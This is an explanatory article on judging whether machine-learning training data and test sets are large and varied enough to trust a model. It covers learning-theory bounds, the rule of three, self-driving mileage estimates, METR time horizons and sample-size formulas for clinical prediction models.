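# Evaluating whether an AI model has been trained on enough data to be reliable

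## What it means for training data to be enough

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers give it inputs paired with the right answers, or long stretches of text in the case of a language model, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. The model's reliability depends heavily on how many examples there are, how varied they are, and how closely they resemble the inputs it will receive in use. Statisticians, safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have each developed methods for judging whether the examples are sufficient. They calculate sample sizes in advance, extrapolate from the gains that earlier data brought, search the data for gaps, and test the trained model for signs that it hasn't learned enough.

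No method can test whether training data is enough until someone has specified the task, the conditions of use (the range and frequency of inputs the model will receive in deployment) and the failure rate that users will tolerate. Suppose a company trains a classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 40,000 images from hospitals A and B, and then sells it to hospital C. Those images might be enough for detecting pneumonia but far too few for telling bacterial from viral pneumonia, and they might be enough for hospital A but not for hospital C. Missing one case in twenty may do little harm if the classifier only sorts the queue for a radiologist who reads every image, but it may kill someone if the hospital sends patients home based on the output. The tolerated rate also has to specify the kind of failure. Where 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that labels every image "healthy"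 is wrong on only 1% of images but misses every case.

Data can fall short in three ways, and collecting more of the same reliably helps with only one of them.

The training data may include too few examples. If only thirty of the 40,000 images show pneumonia in patients with scarred lungs, the classifier is trained on little data about such patients, and a different thirty could have produced a noticeably different classifier. More images from A and B would help.

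The examples may come in the wrong proportions. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 2% on images of standing patients and 12% on images taken at the bedside with a portable machine. At Hospitals A and B, one image in ten is taken at the bedside, so the overall error rate is 3%. Hospital C has a large intensive care unit and takes half its images at the bedside, so the error rate there is 7%. Doubling the number of images from A and B would not change their mix, so the average error rate on them would still understate the error rate at C.

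The data may also lack whole kinds of input. If A and B treat only adults while C also treats children, no number of images from A and B will show how well the classifier works on children.

Data are representative, in the statistical sense, when they contain each kind of input in the same proportion as the conditions of use. Coverage is the share of specified conditions that occur in the data at least once. Engineers in aviation and driving write those conditions down as an operational design domain. Data can cover a condition without being representative. One child among 40,000 adults is enough to cover children, but the data are still badly unrepresentative of hospital C.

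### Training sets, test sets and one large assumption

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to compare versions of the model during development, for instance to decide when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how often the model fails. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate.

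The division matters because success on the training set shows very little about how a model will perform on new inputs. As an extreme case of overfitting, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a rule that stores every training example, repeats the stored answer if the same input turns up again, and answers 0 to everything else. It makes no errors on the training set, but in their example, where half of all inputs call for the answer 1, its true error is one half, the same as a coin toss.

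"True error" here means generalisation error, the probability that the model gives the wrong answer on a fresh input from some distribution. A distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in a source of data. Nobody knows the distribution, so nobody can calculate the generalisation error directly. Most of the theory deals with this by assuming that every example comes independently from the same distribution, and that later inputs come from it too. This assumption is usually shortened to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

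Hospital data can violate the assumption that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Ten images of one patient are not independent, so they carry less information than one image from each of ten patients. Data from hospital C also has a different distribution from data from A and B, which researchers call distribution shift. Even a large test set from A and B estimates the error at those two hospitals, not at C.

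### The classical bound

With the i.i.d. assumption in place, learning theory does supply a number. The framework is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, and the name describes the guarantee: with high probability over the luck of the sample, the learned rule is nearly right. Let H be the set of rules among which the training procedure chooses, and |H| how many there are. Let ε be the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of an unlucky training set. Schapire and Xi (2008), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, prove that if the procedure finds a rule in H that fits all m training examples, and

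m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ that rule has a generalisation error of at most ε. Theorists call the number of examples that a learning method needs its sample complexity.

In the proof, a rule is bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a single random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

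Suppose the pneumonia classifier is a checklist. A radiologist names twenty possible findings, the program picks a subset, and it reports pneumonia if any finding in the subset is present. There are 2^20 such checklists, a little over a million. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 1,686, or about 1,700 images. Doubling the number of checklists adds only about 70 images.

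That figure presumes that some checklist on the list is never wrong, which in medicine is seldom true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give a version without this presumption, which promises only that the learned rule comes within ε of the best rule in H. It requires 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples, and for the same checklists that comes to about 351,000. (Neither version protects against the program that always answers "healthy", if 1% is how common the disease is.)

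The same calculation gives a very poor estimate for a neural network. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so the set of possible networks is finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest using this fact to get rough estimates. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^16,000,000,000 possible states. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, and dividing it by 0.01 gives 1.1 trillion examples.

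The formula can also be solved for the error, which gives an upper limit on the error for a data set of known size. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11.7 million parameters. With 16-bit parameters and 50,000 training images, its upper limit would be about 2,600, even though the error can never exceed 1. Theorists call such bounds vacuous. Schapire and Xi describe the formula as numerically very loose, but they think it captures the right relation between data, error and the richness of the rules.

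The formula goes wrong because it counts every rule the network could have represented, including absurd ones that training would almost never reach. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the number of possible rules matters much less than which ones training tends to select. His simplest example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows for the higher-order terms. It can bend almost anywhere, but the penalty discourages bends that the data don't support. In his experiments, it did as well as or better than both a low-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every data size.

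Wilson's preferred bounds replace the count of rules with the compressed size of the trained model. To compute one, an evaluator trains the model, measures its training error and compressed size, and puts both into a formula. Such bounds can be non-vacuous even for models with billions of parameters, but a non-vacuous bound can still be loose. By Wilson's formula, again with δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits (a little more than a kilobyte) and learns from 50,000 examples has a true error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. Cutting that margin to one point would take about 35 million examples.

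Generalization bounds for language models have also improved but remain loose. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound from the number of parameters per token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), the variance of the loss from token to token, and the performance lost by storing parameters less precisely. Under the usual training recipe, the number of parameters per token stays roughly constant as models grow, while the other two quantities shrink. Larger models can therefore get better guarantees, although counting parameters alone would suggest the opposite. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the bound for the small language model GPT-2 was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. When the calibration sample was reduced from 200,000 to 32,000,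 the bound rose to 20.11, which is worse than random guessing and therefore gives no useful guarantee.

The tightest bounds on test error do not use the network's parameters at all. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them at a time. They then classify each left-out image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the network's last internal layer. Their bound is the sum of three rates, each with a margin for sampling error: how often the vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with one trained on all the data. For ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the bound is within 8.0 percentage points of the measured test error.

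These bounds are a real advance, but they are of limited use to someone deciding how many X-rays to collect. Calculating one requires a trained network and held-out data, and a developer who has both can measure the error on a test set. The calculation also assumes that all the data are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a bound calculated from data at hospitals A and B would not limit the error at hospital C. For large networks, such bounds mostly help researchers explain why learning works, and developers use other methods to decide how much data to collect.

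### No free lunch

Each of these bounds requires someone to choose, before looking at the data, which rules to allow or which to prefer. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that some such choice is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for yes-or-no questions in which the training set is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which a perfect rule exists but the algorithm has, with probability at least 1/7, an error of at least 1/8.

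To see why, take twice as many inputs as there are training examples, all equally likely, and consider every possible way of labelling them. The algorithm sees at most half of the inputs. For any input it has not seen, the labellings can be paired so that each pair differs only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training set, so the algorithm gives the same answer for both and is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all labellings, it errs on half of the unseen inputs, and so on at least a quarter of all inputs. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average or worse, and the figures of 1/7 and 1/8 follow from there. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives the proof in a form that a computer can check line by line.

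The theorem shows that no single sample size is enough for every task. Any particular task may still be learnable, because for each distribution on which one algorithm fails, another algorithm succeeds. The theorem applies to the pneumonia classifier because there are far more possible X-ray images than any training set could contain. The classifier can therefore work on a new patient only if certain assumptions hold. One is that shifting an image by a few pixels leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Another is that pneumonia looks much the same at hospital C as at A and B, which data from A and B cannot confirm.

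Researchers disagree somewhat about how strong the assumptions have to be. Wilson holds that a soft preference for simple rules is enough, and that a learner need not exclude any rule. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a study of an idealised predictor that favours short descriptions, concludes that every learning method, including deep networks, needs restrictive assumptions. The two positions are probably closer than they sound, because a soft preference still reduces accuracy when the true rule is not simple in the way the network favours, and Wilson accepts that a badly chosen preference makes his bounds loose.

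### What engineers ask of data

If quantity alone can't show whether training data are enough, someone has to examine what the data contain. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say data sets should have four properties in *Sufficiency of training data*, their guidance for the University of York's programme on the safety of autonomous systems. The X-ray example can illustrate these properties.

| Property | What Ashmore and colleagues look for | A failure in the X-ray example |
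|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the behaviour wanted in the intended setting | Images from a type of scanner that hospital C does not own |
| Complete | Suitable distributions and combinations of features across the range of inputs | Nearly all pneumonia images come from the bedside machine |
| Balanced | Suitable numbers of examples per class within the data set | 400 images with pneumonia and 39,600 without |
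| Accurate | Sound measurements and labels | Reports that record the wrong diagnosis |

Their example of irrelevant data is German road signs for a car that will drive in Britain. Their example of incomplete data is animal photographs in which the kind of animal correlates with the background, so a model can learn the background instead of the animal. The bedside images have the same problem, because a classifier could score well by recognising the machine.

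In this guidance, "complete" is broader than coverage because it includes the proportions of different cases as well as their presence. Balancing the data can make it less representative. If a developer evens out the classes so that half the images show pneumonia, the disease becomes easier to learn, but the data no longer resembles that of any real hospital. Ashmore and colleagues acknowledge that balance concerns the data set by itself, while completeness concerns the data set within its intended setting. They also want an independent team to have a verification set separate from the data developers use for training and validation. Their four definitions contain no numerical threshold, so whoever argues that the system is safe must judge how much data is enough.

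Practitioners seem to call data "representative" when they cover the situations in which the system must behave safely, more than when they match real-world proportions. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports this from interviews with 16 people at nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. Most worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so the interviews show how some experienced engineers think but not how common the view is. The emphasis on coverage is understandable, because a data set that perfectly mirrors ordinary driving will contain very few emergencies or, as one participant put it, "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average".

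One participant, a product owner who analyses data from vehicle fleets, gave a clear example of data that lacks a whole kind of case. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware in the car. The team could study 10,000 crashes, believe that it understood crashes, and then find that it lacked the most important 10%, which the participant estimated account for 95% of fatal accidents. Ten times as many recordings from the same hardware would not fill this gap. Data can also contain the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions. In one training set, an uneven mix of regions showed up as a directional bias in the model's behaviour.

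Teams often try to fill such gaps with synthetic data, but Gopinath and colleagues heard mixed reports about it. One participant used artificial scenarios for rare cases that are hard to observe on the road. Another warned that synthetic examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them, so the data set grows without covering the boundary between classes any better.

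## How many test cases it takes to show that a model is reliable

The size of a test set limits what it can show about a model's failure rate. A thousand cases are plenty to show that a model fails less than one time in twenty, but showing that it fails as rarely as people expect of cars and aircraft takes far more testing than developers can usually do before release.

### From failures to a failure rate

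Suppose the pneumonia classifier gets 20 of 1,000 test images wrong. Its estimated failure rate is 2%, though another 1,000 images from the same hospitals might have given 14 failures, or 27. If the images are independent and the classifier has the same probability p of failing on each, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures in n cases is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

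Statisticians use this distribution to put a 95% confidence interval around the estimate. The method used to calculate the interval captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For an estimated rate r, the usual approximation is r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n). With r = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 1.1% to 2.9%. An exact calculation from the binomial formula gives 1.2% to 3.1%. To halve the width, the evaluator needs four times as many images.

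The approximation doesn't work when the model never fails, because the interval then has zero width. A simpler calculation uses the probability that a model with failure rate p gets n cases in a row right, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n cases without a failure. The limit is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, and this result is called the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, because the risk may still be above zero.

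By this rule, 300 images without a failure support a limit of 1%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images. One failure raises the 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 cases. It is not the probability that the model is good enough. The test can also reject a good model. A model that fails once in 100,000 cases, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000.

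### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied the same formula to self-driving cars, with each mile as a test case. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

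That figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, and the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate, if it really is.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
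|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The difficulty comes from the rarity of deaths, since the same method requires a manageable number of miles for crashes. A larger fleet shortens the time proportionally, and 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks. But few developers would have that many cars on the road before release, when the evidence is most useful.

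### Can testing alone show very low failure rates?

Engineers faced this problem much earlier with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer whose probability of failure over a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. If it processes ten inputs a second, it may fail on only about 3 inputs in 10^15. Its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers.

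Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the common bugs appear early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of one experimental program as its programmers removed bugs. By their estimate, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an observer who starts with no useful belief, the probability that a system runs for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

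t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand without failure is one half. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a good development process could make up for the missing test evidence. If a process has produced ten successful systems out of ten, similar reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the next will succeed, which is far too low for an aircraft.

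Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used prior evidence to reduce the mileage needed to show that a car is safe. Engineers usually have some evidence of safety before a car first drives on a public road, such as simulations or formal checks of a simple backup system that stops the car. The method combines a safety goal, the engineers' confidence that the car has met it, and a limit on how safe any car could be. It then uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

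Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the chance that the car is slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that the car is safer are then 9 to 1, while 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so testing has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, testing has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

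The 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the assurance comes from the prior and depends on whether the engineers can justify their initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues base much of that initial confidence on backup systems that do not use machine learning, because nobody can yet prove that the learned parts are correct. An X-ray classifier or a language model often has no such backup. The method is also stricter than the classical calculation once deaths have occurred. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, while the classical calculation requires 5 billion.

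The Bayesian method therefore changes the amount of testing needed but does not remove the limit that Littlewood and Strigini described. One of the researchers behind the method wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on prior confidence.

### Why a test set may be smaller than it looks

When similar cases tend to fail together, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same cluster. If the 1,000 X-rays come from 100 patients with ten images each, and ρ is 0.5, the test set gives about as much information as 180 independent images. The interval around 2% then widens to about 0% to 4%.

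Near-duplicates can reduce the effective number of test cases much further. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. If a vision system handles every frame correctly, the result shows that it can cope with one short drive, which is very weak evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for small subgroups than for the whole test set. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule of three also applies to groups of patients by age or gender. If the classifier makes no errors on 30,000 images, of which 150 show children, the upper limit for children is 2%, 200 times the limit for the whole set. If 1% of the images show pneumonia, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases is 1%. Evaluators can collect extra cases from small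 groups, but they then have to reweight the overall result to match each group's share of cases in actual use.

Repeated use of a test set makes the results look better than they are. Imagine that a developer tests twenty versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best. If every version has a true failure rate of 2% and they fail independently, the best one will typically show about 12 failures, or 1.2%. The formula from the classical bound gives the correction, with |H| equal to 20: to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for whichever version passes, the developer needs about 60,000 failure-free cases instead of 30,000. That assumes that the developer fixed the twenty versions in advance. If each test result influences the next version, the correction has to be larger. (Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, also makes scores too high.)

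Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing software after a failure can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. This concern is stronger for neural networks, because retraining can change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original failure.

Wrong labels also limit what a test can show. If 1% of the labels in a set of 30,000 images are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 300 times. Wrong labels can hide failures too, when the labeller and the model make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on*, observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is right) had become more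 important.

Experts can be unreliable judges of the correct answer. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event. Individual reviewers recognised an estimated 6% to 93% of the real events, with an average of 65%. Pooling their judgements helped a great deal. If at least 14 of the 30 reported an event, the probability that it was real exceeded 99%.

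### Average success and reliability

A model can succeed often enough to be useful and still be far from reliable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

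METR estimates the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon is much shorter when users want more reliability. If doubling a task's length doubles the odds of failure, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 34 minutes and its 99% horizon about 83 seconds. These two figures are illustrations, not METR's estimates, because the slope of METR's fitted curve varies between models. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

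Newer models have much longer time horizons than GPT-5. In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much reliability varies between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. A user with one particular task may therefore find that GPT-5 always succeeds or always fails at it. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, ρ is two thirds, and six runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks.

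### The result holds for one distribution

Time horizons also depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, although the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' figures by up to a quarter. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

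The same restriction applies to the driving figures. A member of a system-safety mailing list calculated that 100 cars could match the human crash rate by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that they would have to do so "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers. A million miles on dry motorways would be little evidence of how reliably the cars drive on city streets in snow.

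Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing a change of city could require. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim there. If the engineers are certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no more miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The same numbers apply to a new version of the software in the same city.

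More test cases from the old distribution cannot show how reliable a model is on a new one. A million independent test images from hospitals A and B would be enough to estimate the classifier's 3% error rate there to within about 0.03 percentage points, but they would not show that its error rate at hospital C is 7%.

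## Calculating a sample size before training

The number of training cases needed to build a good model depends heavily on the kind of model and on how predictable the outcome is. This makes it harder to calculate in advance than the number of test cases needed to measure a failure rate, which is the same for a short checklist and a large neural network. Medical statisticians have the most developed methods for calculating training sample sizes, partly because researchers have to justify a sample size in grant applications and study protocols before they recruit anyone.

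These methods mostly concern clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Many of these models are logistic regressions, which multiply each predictor, such as age or temperature, by a coefficient learned from the data, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability.

### Ten events per variable

For many years researchers relied on the rule of thumb that a study should have at least ten events for each variable in the model, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. Under this rule, a pneumonia model with 20 variables would need 200 patients with pneumonia. The study would need 667 patients in total if 30% of them have pneumonia, and 20,000 if 1% do.

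In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) explain why they gave up the rule of ten events per variable. The rule came from simulations in the 1990s that mainly measured how precisely a study estimates the coefficients, not how accurately the finished model predicts. Later researchers proposed anything from fewer than ten events per variable to fifty. The word "variable" is also misleading, because a tumour grade with three levels needs two coefficients, and a curved effect of age needs two or more. The count also has to include predictors that the researchers tried and discarded, since these contribute to overfitting too.

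The events-per-variable rule also ignores how common each predictor is. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016) studied rare predictors in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models is not simply related to events per variable*, drawing repeated samples from more than two million patient records. If only 1% of patients have a condition, 200 events may include just two or three patients with it, which is very little data for estimating its effect.

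The rule of ten events per candidate predictor is nearly useless for models that select predictors during training. *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?* (John, Kors and colleagues, 2020) used American insurance records with between 60,000 and 95,000 candidate predictors. The rule would require at least 600,000 events, but the typical prediction problem in their largest database had 10,000 to 17,000. The models kept a median of 588 predictors, a number nobody could have known before training. In the median case, a model trained on about a fifth of the available events ranked patients by risk nearly as well, although good ranking does not guarantee that the predicted probabilities are right.

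### The criteria that replaced it

Riley and colleagues calculate a separate sample size for each of several requirements and take the largest. Their software, pmsampsize, does the arithmetic.

The requirement that usually decides the answer is a limit on overfitting. An overfitted model gives predictions that are too extreme, and statisticians correct them by shrinking the coefficients towards zero. The shrinkage factor S is the number by which the coefficients should be multiplied to suit new patients. Where half of all patients have the disease, an S of 0.5 means that patients given a 90% risk really have a risk of about 75%. With an S of 0.9, the usual target, their risk is about 88%. The sample size needed is

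n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)),

where n is the number of patients, p is the number of candidate coefficients, ln is the natural logarithm, and R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how well the researchers expect the model to fit in new patients. With p = 20, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.2, R²/S is 0.222, and the logarithm of 0.778 is −0.2513. Multiplying by −0.1 gives 0.02513, and 20 divided by 0.02513 is 796 patients. If the researchers expect an R² of only 0.1, they need 1,698.

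The formula builds on work that van Houwelingen and le Cessie published in 1990. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better a model fits than one that gives everyone the average risk. It equals −n ln(1 − R²), where R² is the apparent value in the training data. A useless predictor raises this statistic by about 1 through luck, so p coefficients account for about p of it. The genuine share of the improvement, S, is therefore about 1 + p/(n ln(1 − R²)). The apparent R² is roughly the true R² divided by S. Substituting this into the expression for S and solving for n gives the formula.

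The hard part is choosing R² before the study. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Cox-Snell R² has a maximum below 1 that depends on how common the outcome is. It is 0.75 when half of patients have the outcome, 0.33 when 5% do and 0.11 when 1% do. An R² of 0.1 is therefore modest if half of patients have the outcome, but close to the maximum if only 1% do. Riley and colleagues recommend basing R² on earlier models and choosing a low value when in doubt, because a lower R² leads to a larger sample.

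A further requirement limits the gap between the model's fit in the training data and its true fit in new patients. Riley and colleagues measure fit as R² divided by its maximum, so that a perfect model scores 1, and allow a gap of 0.05. The same formula gives the sample size if S is set to R²/(R² + 0.05 × the maximum R²). For 20 coefficients, an R² of 0.2 and an outcome that 5% of patients have, S is 0.924 and the study needs 1,079 patients, more than the 796 required to limit overfitting.

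The study also has to estimate the average risk precisely. If a share φ of patients have the outcome, estimating φ to within 0.05 takes (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ) patients, which is 385 when φ is one half and only 73 when it is 5%. But a margin of five percentage points is nearly useless around a risk of 5%. Narrowing it to one point raises the 73 to 1,825, which would then be the largest figure in the example. (For models with up to 30 coefficients, Riley and colleagues also limit the average error in the predicted probabilities. With ten coefficients and an outcome that 30% of patients have, keeping that error to 0.05 takes 461 patients.)

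Their examples show how far off the old rule could be. A model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that affects about 5% of pregnancies, needs data from 5,249 women if it has 30 candidate coefficients and an expected R² of 0.05, which works out to 8.75 events per coefficient. A model with 20 coefficients, an expected R² of 0.1 and an outcome that 30% of patients have needs 25.5 events per coefficient.

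Many published models would meet neither standard. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review of models for yes-or-no outcomes, cites an earlier review in which 67% of studies had a high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

### Why the formulas do not carry over to flexible models

The shrinkage formula gives an absurdly large sample size for a neural network. For ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, the result is about 466 million patients at an R² of 0.2. As with the classical PAC bound, counting parameters greatly overstates how freely a trained network fits noise. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, has no fixed list of coefficients to count.

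Counting only the predictors would underestimate the sample size a flexible model needs. Such models routinely try both combinations of predictors and different cut-off points for each one, so they have many more ways to fit noise than a regression on the same data.

van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, measured the difference by simulation. They took records of patients with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury and minor head injury, and copied them until each group had between 17,000 and 26,000 records. They fitted five kinds of model to each group and used each fitted model in turn to generate new outcomes, so that every method had a turn at matching the true pattern. Then they trained all five methods on samples of increasing size, 100 times per size. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher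 risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. A method had enough data when its AUC on the training sample was less than 0.01 above its AUC on separate records.

Logistic regression generally reached that point with 20 to 50 events per variable, though it often needed more in the cancer group. Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary that can curve) still showed large gaps with more than 200 events per variable. In the cancer group, random forests needed 850, even when a random forest had generated the outcomes. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that flexible methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

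That multiple is a warning, not a conversion factor, because the researchers mostly used default settings and tuning might have reduced the gaps. A large gap also doesn't mean that a model predicts badly. The random forests did about as well as logistic regression on the separate records, but their scores on the training data were much too high. This matters less to a developer who has a proper test set.

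### Simulating the study before running it

If no formula fits the model, researchers can simulate the whole study at different sample sizes and measure the model's performance at each. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) presents pmsims, a software package that does this for any kind of model. Riley's formulas aim for adequate performance on average, so a study that meets such a target can still have close to an even chance of producing a model that falls below it. By default, pmsims looks for a sample size at which 80% of studies would produce a good enough model, a standard called assurance.

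The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher describes the expected data (the type of outcome, and how many predictors are informative and how many are noise), the kind of model and the measure of performance. The researcher also states how well the model should do with unlimited data and how much worse is acceptable. If the ideal AUC is 0.82 and the acceptable loss is 0.02, the target is 0.80.
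2. The software adjusts its artificial population until the model reaches the ideal performance on very large samples.
3. It draws training sets of various sizes from that population, trains a model on each and tests every model on fresh artificial patients. To save computing time, it fits a statistical curve to the results so far and runs most of its simulations near the sizes where the answer probably lies.
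4. It reports the smallest size at which the 20th percentile of performance exceeds the target.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared pmsims with other methods on three prediction problems. The table gives the number of patients needed for logistic regression. For the two simulation packages, pmsims and samplesizedev, the target was 80% assurance that S would be at least 0.9.

| Patients with the outcome | Predictors | AUC | pmsims | samplesizedev | Range across all methods |
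|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 10 | 0.82 | 3,510 | 940 | 200 to 6,000 |
| 11% | 44 | 0.86 | 4,198 | 5,047 | 1,000 to 15,000 |
| 25% | 17 | 0.80 | 1,439 | 1,857 | 1,000 to 15,000 |

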